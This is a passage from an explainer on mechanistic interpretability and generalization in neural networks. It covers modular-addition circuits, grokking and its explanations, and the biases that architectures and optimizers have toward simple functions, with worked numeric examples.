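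Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a remainder problem into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, a number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is in both the list 3, 10, 17, … and the list 10, 23, 36, …, and the only number up to 90 in both is 10.

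A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors that would give exact remainder classes like those in the theorem, but a wave can pick out similar sets. For example, a unit with frequency 17 that responds most strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to 7 and 52, then to 14 and 45, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. McCracken and colleagues call such a set, whose members are a few steps of 7 from the peak, an approximate coset. Other frequencies pick out sets with other spacings, and the answer is the number where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues also prove that randomly chosen frequencies give a good margin when their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew at about that rate.

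They tested the idea on plain feed-forward networks and on transformers with one to four layers. In the plain networks, they could replace the input to every unit with simple waves in a and b and still keep 100 per cent test accuracy. The transformers' later layers also needed waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that match exact remainder classes, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes that units respond in waves, though, and its template doesn't specify how a network computes them. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures.

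*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, challenged the distinction between clock and pizza more directly. In the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples, one clock and one pizza, the signals entering the feed-forward units formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the units responded most strongly to almost the same input pairs whether attention was constant or ordinary. The researchers concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They did find a torus in networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

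This conflicts less with the earlier findings than it seems to. Nanda and colleagues measured the waves in a + b after the feed-forward units, whereas the disc comes before them, and those units can turn the disc into the waves. The disc does contradict the idea that attention has already added the angles. The pizza and clock networks still differ at their outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured the share of the variation in the right answer's logit that remains when a − b is fixed, and found 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network.

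Later work has not settled how many algorithms there are. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies the same measure to networks that add modulo 31 and finds values between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run, well on the clock side. It also notes that a good fit is weak evidence for either algorithm, since functions built for one explain 81 per cent of the variance in the other's logits. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, describes the 2025 work as unifying all known addition algorithms, but *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) still lists angle addition, the pizza and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem side by side.

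Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues refer to a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical implementation of that procedure. A clock, a pizza and a table of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 are the same algorithm if only the problem matters. If every weight matters, even two clocks that differ only in the order of their units are different algorithms. The approximate theorem is between these extremes because it groups the clock with the pizza but excludes the table.

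The best description of a network depends on what we want to predict. Predicting which sums will fail after damage to one circle requires knowing whether the network is a clock or a pizza, but knowing that it combines waves correctly is enough to predict whether it will handle sums it has never seen. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three idealized networks, which use cosine waves, square waves or a mixture, and proves that all three reach perfect accuracy as their hidden layer widens. Whether they count as one algorithm or three also depends on the level of description we choose.

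### Shared subspaces in separately trained networks

Another approach is to look for what separately trained networks have in common, without naming an algorithm in advance. Schiffman's method searches a layer's activations for directions along which they vary between inputs and which also affect the output, and keeps the few that matter most. These directions span a subspace that Schiffman calls an algorithmic core. Two ablations test the core. It is sufficient if the network still works when only the core remains, and necessary if performance drops to chance when the core is removed.

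The simplest test used a four-state Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each step the chain stayed where it was with probability 0.75 and otherwise moved to the next state. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers on it from different random starts, and all three reached an accuracy of 0.748, where 0.75 is the best possible. Their weights were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarity close to zero.

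Each network had a three-dimensional subspace of its 64-dimensional activations that was both sufficient and necessary for its accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 0.748 when only the subspace was kept and fell to between 0.24 and 0.26, about the level of guessing, when it was removed. The subspaces differed in direction from network to network. Their pairwise overlap was 0.027 to 0.031, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the angles between them ranged from 76 to 89 degrees. Random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by 3/64, or 0.047, on average, so these were no better aligned than chance.

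The contents matched much better. A linear map between the coordinates of any two subspaces gave correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96. Random subspaces gave 0.89, 0.65 and 0.16 in a control with twelve networks, so the third correlation is stronger evidence of a match than the first two. Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the next position in the subspace from the current one. Its eigenvalues, which determine how a linear system rotates and shrinks, were 0.75 ± 0.25i and between 0.48 and 0.51. The chain's own eigenvalues are 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.50.

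The task itself explains much of this agreement. A good predictor has to distinguish four states, and four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. Any network that solved the task well would probably need such a subspace. The result is therefore better evidence that different weights can hold the same information than that training tends towards one of several possible algorithms.

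Modular addition can be solved in more ways, and a network's internals can keep changing after its answers are perfect. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53, and all three had perfect test accuracy by epoch 800. When weight decay stayed on until epoch 20,000, their subspaces grew from about 15 to about 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but the number Schiffman had to remove to break the network rose sharply. By the end, the networks used almost all of the 26 possible frequencies. In copies that continued without weight decay from epoch 900, the subspaces stayed compact.

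Weight decay penalizes many small weights less than a few large ones, which can explain why it makes a network's internals more elaborate. If one frequency supplies a whole margin of 1, the penalty is 1² = 1. If 26 frequencies supply 1/26 each, the penalty is 26 × (1/26)² = 1/26. This sum treats all frequencies as equally useful, but Schiffman's fuller version also favors using all of them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Nanda and colleagues trained with the same weight decay setting for 40,000 epochs and their network used only five frequencies. Their network had one layer, while Schiffman's had two and was trained with dropout and small batches, so any of these differences could matter.

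Schiffman's paper is a single-author preprint with public code. It adequately supports the claim that such subspaces exist in these small networks, because the experiments take little compute to repeat and include controls that could have failed. The general claim in the title needs more evidence. The results on large language models are the most striking, but they depend more on one person's choices of prompts, scores and layers, and they still need independent confirmation.

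Those results come from six models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights: three sizes of GPT-2, plus LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Schiffman gave them beginnings of sentences, such as "The key to the cabinets", and compared the logits for "are" and "were" with those for "is" and "was". In the late layers of every model, a single axis controlled the choice between singular and plural verbs. The table gives the probability that a model scores a plural verb higher after a plural subject than after a singular one, where 0.5 is chance.

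| Intervention | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Only the axis kept | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Axis removed | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Axis flipped | 0.02 to 0.09 |

After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis in one model lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along the axis also correlated between models, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 with the other models included.

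Removing the axis made the models choose the wrong verb instead of making them neutral, probably because each prompt also contained a second noun of the opposite number, such as "cabinets". Information about number therefore remained elsewhere in the activations. An axis in the late layers also shows what a model has computed about the subject but not how, since two models could identify the subject through different steps and still represent the result in the same way.

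Schiffman's other language task gives more evidence about the steps themselves. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the models have to notice which name is repeated and choose the other one. They needed subspaces at two places, the repeated name and the final word. Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts the second subspace's activations from the first's. One model's matrix, translated into another model's coordinates, predicted on average 60 per cent of how the second subspace responded to a change in the first, compared with 77 per cent for the other model's own matrix. The matrix summarises several layers of computation, so the models may still have different attention circuits between the two places.

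## Networks that memorize first and generalize later

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed memorized its training pairs before it used the clock algorithm, and it got the other pairs right only thousands of epochs later. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Training accuracy is already 100 per cent when the change comes, so it gives no sign of the change beforehand.

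### The first report

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights to fill in the tables of mathematical operations. Each number was a separate symbol, so the networks had no information about size or order. In the best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half stayed low until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

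The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it started to fall again. A developer who followed the common rule of stopping training when the held-out loss begins to climb would have stopped long before the network generalized.

The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. On a table of permutations, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries used for training, removing one percentage point of the entries lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose almost together. The networks never generalized on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

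Weight decay helped more than any other change Power and colleagues tried, and it required less than half as much data as most of the others. But they ran the division example without it to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

### Three stages in one training run

Nanda and colleagues knew that their finished network relied on five frequencies, so they could check how much it had used them earlier in training. They defined two measures:

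- restricted loss: the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits. It is low if the clock algorithm can do the task alone.
- excluded loss: the loss on the training pairs without those five frequencies. It is low if the network can answer the training pairs from memory.

| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
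| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation the training and test losses both look flat, but the network is gradually changing how it answers the training pairs. The sum of its squared weights falls smoothly in this stage and sharply during clean-up, which suggests that weight decay drives both stages. Test accuracy jumps only when the network loses its memorized answers.

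A made-up example shows why the jump comes so late. Suppose a network with 113 possible answers has a clock part and a memorizing part. On training pairs, both parts add to the logit of the right answer. On held-out pairs, the clock part still does, but the memorizing part adds to the logit of a wrong answer. All other logits are zero.

| Logit from the clock part | Logit from the memorizing part | Training loss | Test loss |
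|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005 | 10.01 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.005 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

The two parts always add up to 10 on the training pairs, so the training loss is the same in every row. In the second row the clock part has already reached 4, but the network still gets held-out pairs wrong because the other part is larger, at 6.

Computing the restricted loss requires first working out the final algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. The right measure also depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that the number of dominant frequencies tracks progress well for addition, but that a bias towards sines or cosines in the weights is a better sign for multiplication.

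### Why the network switches

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by the size of the weights each solution needs. They use "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and suppose that two kinds fit the training data, one memorizing and one generalizing. Once a circuit answers every training pair correctly, larger logits still lower the loss, but they need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The more efficient circuit produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

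In their simulation, a circuit that produces a logit of size w has the norm

norm = P × w^(1/1.2)

where P is 1 for the generalizing circuit and 2 for the memorizing one. For a logit of 10, the norms are 6.8 and 13.6. The penalty is 0.0025 times the squared norm, which gives 0.12 for the generalizing circuit and 0.46 for the memorizing one. Either circuit alone has a training loss of 0.005. Moving from one to the other leaves the training loss where it was and cuts the penalty by three quarters.

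Efficiency alone would not produce a delay, so the generalizing circuit must also be slower to learn. When Varma and colleagues simulated two circuits that were learned equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss. When they made the generalizing circuit the less efficient one, the test loss never fell. Both circuits were fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths, so the simulation shows that these conditions are enough for grokking but gives little evidence about how they arise in real networks. Varma and colleagues leave open why the generalizing circuit is learned more slowly.

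### How much data it takes

A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, while a generalizing circuit already gets new examples right. Varma and colleagues therefore expected memorizing circuits to become less efficient as the training set grows, and generalizing circuits to stay equally efficient. They tested this on addition modulo 113 with networks that had memorized random labels and networks that relied almost entirely on the clock algorithm. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce logits of a given size when they had more examples to store, and the clock networks did not.

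The two efficiencies should then cross at some critical dataset size. Below it, memorizing is more efficient and grokking should not happen. The theory also predicts that a network will go back to memorizing if it has generalized and then continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking.

They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until every answer was right, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a threshold size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. As they had predicted, the threshold was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, because the strength of the penalty does not change which circuit has the smaller penalty. Accuracy also fell in many of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks, often to nearly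 zero. This is the strongest evidence for their account, since they predicted the drop before looking for it.

The theory also allows, but does not require, a network near the critical size to end with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended that way, one of them with 83 per cent test accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and Varma and colleagues expect many of the six to do the same with more training.

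The critical size also depends on a network's training history. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached about 70 per cent test accuracy, while networks that had first learned the full table kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never learned to generalize on addition modulo 53 at the usual weight decay, but did with five times as much. This seems to conflict with the prediction about weight decay, but the networks may only have needed more time. The theory concerns where training ends, and weight decay strongly affects how long it takes to get there. Schiffman measured the delay at different strengths and found it close to inversely proportional to weight decay, so doubling the weight decay roughly halves the delay. He also found shorter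 delays for larger moduli and no grokking within 50,000 steps for moduli 11, 13 and 17. His explanation is that larger moduli offer more usable frequencies, each of which speeds up the change. A critical dataset size would predict the same trend, because the same training fraction contains more pairs when the modulus is larger.

### Grokking without weight decay

The division run that made grokking famous had no weight decay, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself mildly favours the generalizing circuit and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking without some regularization. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

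*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these failures to rounding. Softmax divides the exponential of one logit by the sum of the exponentials of all of them. If the right answer's logit is 22 above each of the 112 others, the other exponentials add up to only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times the right answer's. Standard 32-bit arithmetic loses an amount that small, so the right answer's computed probability is exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, the gradient for the right answer vanishes, and learning stalls.

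Networks reach this point because, after fitting the training data, they can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all their logits, which changes none of their answers. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradients line up strongly with this direction. They then intervened in several ways:

- Computing softmax in 64-bit arithmetic postponed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further.
- Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly produced grokking without regularization on modular addition, on a parity task and on 200 handwritten digits.
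- Removing the part of the gradient that only scales the logits made networks generalize quickly, with no memorizing phase beforehand.

In the second experiment, the weight norm rose substantially while the networks generalized, so a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. This explains why learning without weight decay is slow and then stops. It does not explain why the network finds the general rule once learning can continue, so the preference for that solution must have another source.

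The delay also depends on how the numbers are presented. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own input unit, memorizing became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Another group of explanations of grokking focuses on how much a network's features change from their random initial values. In the lazy regime, they hardly change, and the network behaves like a linear model built on its initial features. In the rich regime, the network learns new features. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that a network groks when it first fits the training data with its initial features and later learns better ones. This requires a lazy start, initial features that suit the task badly, and enough data to generalize eventually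 but not immediately.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same course mathematically, with the weights moving quickly to the lazy solution and then drifting slowly towards the rich one. This matches the earlier picture of a surface of perfect fits, along which the weights can move without changing the training loss.

In support of this account, *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of training, reports that methods that take a network out of the lazy regime, such as starting with smaller weights, also remove the delay in generalization. Grokking would then be a result of poor initialization. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Their explanation is that training loss is low whenever the weight norm is large enough, but test loss is low only in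 a middle range of norms.

Feature learning can't fully explain grokking, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no features to learn. They suggest that grokking may occur in any model whose search is guided by both error and complexity. The circuit account is a version of this idea that measures complexity by weight norm. However, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the causal role of weight norm is still unclear. The efficiency account is well supported where weight decay is present, and the lazy and numerical accounts mostly explain why generalization takes so long.

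### Falling complexity

If grokking replaces a long list of answers with a short rule, the weights might become easier to compress. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, measured compressibility by the length of the shortest program that could produce the weights. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so they estimated it by rounding the weights, splitting them into small blocks of bits, and scoring each block by how often small simulated computers produce it.

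On a modular task with modulus 97, the network fitted its training data within a few epochs, and its validation loss reached zero after about 1,000 epochs. The estimated complexity stayed high until the validation loss reached zero, then fell and kept falling. A measure that falls only after the network has generalized cannot predict grokking. In a network that overfitted images of clothing, the estimate rose instead.

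Schiffman's networks used more and more frequencies after they had grokked. This seemingly opposite result is compatible with the other study's if the extra frequencies follow a regular pattern, because such a pattern compresses well however often it repeats. Neither study tested this on the other's networks.

### Language-model pretraining

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also followed Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, through pretraining. Its estimated complexity kept falling after the loss had levelled off. They caution that the result does not extend to overfitting, because the model went through its data only once, and that they did not compare different random starts. The result shows that the network kept changing internally while its loss was nearly constant, but not that it switched from memorizing to generalizing.

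In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code and two kinds of question answering.

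They reported "local" grokking, but found no moment at which the whole model grokked. When they matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, they saw that accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model learned later. Over the same period, the sequences of experts that handled different texts became more alike, which suggests that the model was processing the texts in more similar ways.

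This use of the word is much looser than in the experiments on arithmetic. A model can have a low loss on a text because it predicts the text well, without having stored it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this happens with texts the model has not yet seen. They also focused on questions that the model ended up answering consistently, so accuracy on them was certain to rise at some point. The larger problem is that OLMoE kept training on new text, whereas the arithmetic networks saw the same examples repeatedly. The gains on the test questions could therefore come from the new text rather than from delayed generalization from the old text.

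## How architecture and optimizer favour some solutions

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on modular addition without weight decay, and the networks still learned the general rule, so something other than weight decay must favour it. This could be the architecture, which makes some functions easier to express than others, or the optimizer, which reaches some weight settings before others. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

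### Why a learner needs a preference

In the modulo-7 example, 7^19 functions fit the 30 training pairs. If the true function were equally likely to be any of them, any answer a learner gave for a held-back pair would be right for exactly one in seven of the possible functions. Every learner would therefore get one in seven held-back pairs right on average.

No-free-lunch theorems show that a learner can do better than chance on some targets only by doing worse than chance on others. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested a learner with no preference among functions. The task had seven yes/no inputs, which makes 128 possible cases, and the learner saw the answers to 64 of them. It then picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit those answers. On the other 64 cases it did no better than guessing.

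### Gradient descent on a linear model

In a linear model, we can work out exactly which fit gradient descent reaches. The model's output is w·x, the sum of each input number times its weight. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for a training example (x, y) is (w·x − y)x, which is a number times the input itself. Each step therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. After any number of steps,

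w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

where w₀ is the starting point. If training starts at zero, the weights never leave the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such sums.

When there are more weights than examples, many weight settings fit perfectly, and the one in the span has the smallest norm. To see why, call it w and let w + v be any other perfect fit. The two give the same output on every training input, so v·xᵢ = 0 for each i. Since w is a sum of multiples of those inputs, w·v = 0 as well, and

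|w + v|² = |w|² + |v|²

which is larger than |w|² unless v is zero.

Suppose a linear model with two weights and no bias is trained by gradient descent on a single data point, x = (1, 1) with y = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so the two weights always change by the same amount. Training that starts from weights (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), which has a squared norm of 2. With starting weights (3, 0), the output is 3, which is 1 too high, so each weight falls by 0.5 and training ends at (2.5, −0.5), which has a squared norm of 6.5. Both trained models have zero loss, but for the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.5.

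With a little weight decay, the second model's weights would keep changing after it had fitted the data. Its weights are (1, 1) plus 1.5 × (1, −1), and the data point has no influence on the (1, −1) part. Weight decay shrinks that part by a fixed fraction at every step until the weights are close to (1, 1). The model's output for (1, 0) drifts from 2.5 to about 1 while the training loss hardly changes, much as in grokking.

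The result also depends on the optimizer. For x = (2, 1) and y = 5, gradient descent from zero ends at (2, 1). An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry moves both weights equally and ends near (1.67, 1.67).

A preference for weights with a small norm can favour a shared pattern over memorized answers. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives a toy example, in which a linear model with six weights learns from four examples. Each example has a feature of its own, and all four share the sixth feature, which always predicts the answer. The weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) fit the data by memorizing, with a squared norm of 4. Every example's gradient raises the sixth weight, so it grows four times as fast as each of the first four. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8), with a squared norm of 0.8. On a held-out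 example whose right answer is −1, the gradient descent weights give −0.8 and the memorizing weights give 0. When the sixth feature carries no information, gradient descent ends at the memorizing weights.

Chatterjee and Zielinski think that deep networks change most in directions where the gradients of many examples agree, because those gradients add up. This would explain why networks learn shared patterns before noise. In image classifiers, their measure of agreement differed greatly between real and random data. When they changed gradient descent to suppress directions that only a few examples support, the networks memorized less and generalized better. This is better evidence for their explanation than the measurement alone, because it shows the effect of changing the optimizer.

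The minimum-norm derivation does not extend to deep networks, because their gradient is no longer a multiple of the input. Researchers have still looked for a comparable effect there. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a belief that the optimizer's bias is a key factor in generalization, but adds that the theoretical understanding of it is still limited.

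### Most random weights compute simple functions

Other researchers think the preference exists before training starts. Consider a single unit with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b uniformly between −1 and 1, the unit gives the same output for every input in 26 of 48 draws on average. It computes "both inputs are 1" in only one of 48. The constant functions are common because they only need b to outweigh w₁ and w₂, which many settings achieve.

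Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found the same effect on a much larger scale. Their network had seven yes/no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and could express almost all of the 2^128 functions of those inputs. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas uniform sampling from 2^128 functions would almost never repeat one. From the shape of the distribution, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

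The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as its list of 128 answers and measured how far a standard compression method could shorten the list. All the high-probability functions had low complexity on this measure, in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is the approximate complexity of f in bits, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Changing how the weights were drawn made little difference.

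The preference for simple functions has to be strong to offset the far greater number of complex ones. Roughly 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. With a weaker preference, it is more likely to compute a complex one.

Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the preference for simple functions. In networks with tanh units, larger initial weights make complex functions more likely. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 cases until every answer was right. When the target was simple, networks with larger initial weights did much worse on the other 64 cases. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function in these networks, and training did not make up for the weakened preference.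 On very complex targets, networks did badly with either size of initial weights.

A weakness of this experiment is that larger initial weights also change how gradient descent behaves. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting the outcome without training. They combined the probabilities from random weights with an estimate of how likely functions of each complexity are to fit the data. Their predictions matched the main trends in the functions that trained networks learned.

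### Guessing the weights

If the architecture is the main reason networks generalize, they should generalize even without gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this with a method they call guess and check. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, kept the network if it classified all the training images correctly, and otherwise drew again. The number of draws needed grows very quickly with the size of the training set. Random guessing labels 32 two-class images correctly about once in four billion tries, so the team used only 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

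Chiang and colleagues guessed the weights of a small convolutional network at random, instead of training it, until it fit the training images. The network had more than 10,000 weights, enough to fit those images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but guessing rarely produced a network that did both. The guessed networks did much better than linear models and about as well as trained networks with a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize take up much more space than those that do not.

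Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only within narrow ranges of loss. Because scaling the weights can lower the loss by itself, they normalized the weights before computing it. They acknowledged that the trained networks would do much better if the losses weren't matched, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced much of the agreement to the starting weights. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

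| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent | uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent | standard scaled initialization | 96.3% |

Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its logits are large too. Once it classifies the training images correctly, its loss is close to zero, the gradients are tiny, and training practically stops. With smaller starting weights, gradient descent continues to improve the fit. The starting point also mattered in the linear model, where (3, 0) led to a worse fit than (0, 0). Peleg and Hein ran gradient descent on networks they had found by guessing, and it improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, although they already fitted the training data perfectly.

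Their results suggest that the architecture plays a large role. The guessed networks were right 82.8 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent, even though no optimizer had guided them. Networks trained by well-initialized gradient descent had an error rate of about 4 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for the guessed ones. Wider networks did better when trained but not when guessed, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Deeper networks did no better, and often worse, with both methods, which they attribute to the architecture. They only studied tiny training sets, and they do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

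Mathematical results on guessing are also mixed. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorization, in which a model must recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements by expressing it as a product of other matrices. They proved that guessing gets worse as these matrices grow wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data. Each entry of a wide product is a sum of many random terms, so the entries look increasingly like independent noise, and the measurements then give no information about the rest of the matrix. For linear models with suitably normalized weights, they proved that guessing improves with depth until it is perfect. Gradient descent generalized well at every width and depth in their experiments.

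Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, reach a more favourable result for guessing. They consider a network of width W and depth D with random weights that fit n examples, and suppose that a smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data. Up to constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong answer on a new input is then at most

w × d × W × D / n

The large network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways, so weight settings that compute the small network's function fill a large volume of weight space. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the numerator of the bound is 200,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. This does not contradict the theorem on matrix factorization. The bound rises with W, so it also becomes useless if the network keeps getting wider while the data stay the same. Madhow and Wang also assume ReLU units, which output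 max(x, 0), while the result on width covers functions such as tanh.

The evidence supports a role for both architecture and optimizer. Architecture makes simple functions common enough that even random search can find useful ones, and gradient descent from a good starting point often finds better ones than random search. Nobody has tested random search on a large dataset because it would take too long, so how much each contributes in modern networks is unknown.

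### A bound that counts bits

The Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations, limits how far a simple solution's error on new data can exceed its training error. This holds whether the architecture or the optimizer favoured that solution.

Start with one function, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its training error is an average over n independent examples. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error is more than ε above this average is at most e^(−2nε²). Training chooses a function after looking at the data, however, so the guarantee must hold for every function at once. That takes three further steps:

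1. Fix a code that describes each function as a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. For any code like this, the sum of 2^(−K) over all functions is at most 1, where K is the length of a function's string.
2. Allow a function of K bits a failure chance of δ × 2^(−K). The total chance that the guarantee fails for any function is then at most δ.
3. Set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solve for ε.

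The result is

ε = √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.01, a solution that can be described in 5,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.19. If it makes no training errors, it will misclassify at most 19 per cent of new images, with 99 per cent confidence. Random labels for the same images take about 166,000 bits to write down. Any function that reproduces them needs about as many, because someone with the function and the images could recover the labels. The formula then gives a bound of 1.07, which rules nothing out because no error rate exceeds 1.

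*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses the Occam bound to argue that a network's ability to fit random labels is not mysterious. Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound depends on the function that training found, so it can differ between real and random labels. A network flexible enough to memorize noise can therefore still have a good generalization guarantee when it fits real data with a function that has a short description.

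Wilson also reproduces the behaviour in a much simpler model. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise perfectly. If training penalizes the higher powers more strongly, the polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the higher powers only when the data require them. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because it favours some solutions without ruling any out.

To apply the bound to a real network, researchers compress the trained network, measure its training error and file size, and put both into the formula. They have to compress it drastically, because with 50,000 examples the bound guarantees nothing if the file is larger than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. Uncompressed, 1.65 million weights stored in 16 bits each take up 3.3 megabytes. Wilson reports that Lotfi and others obtained an error bound of 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

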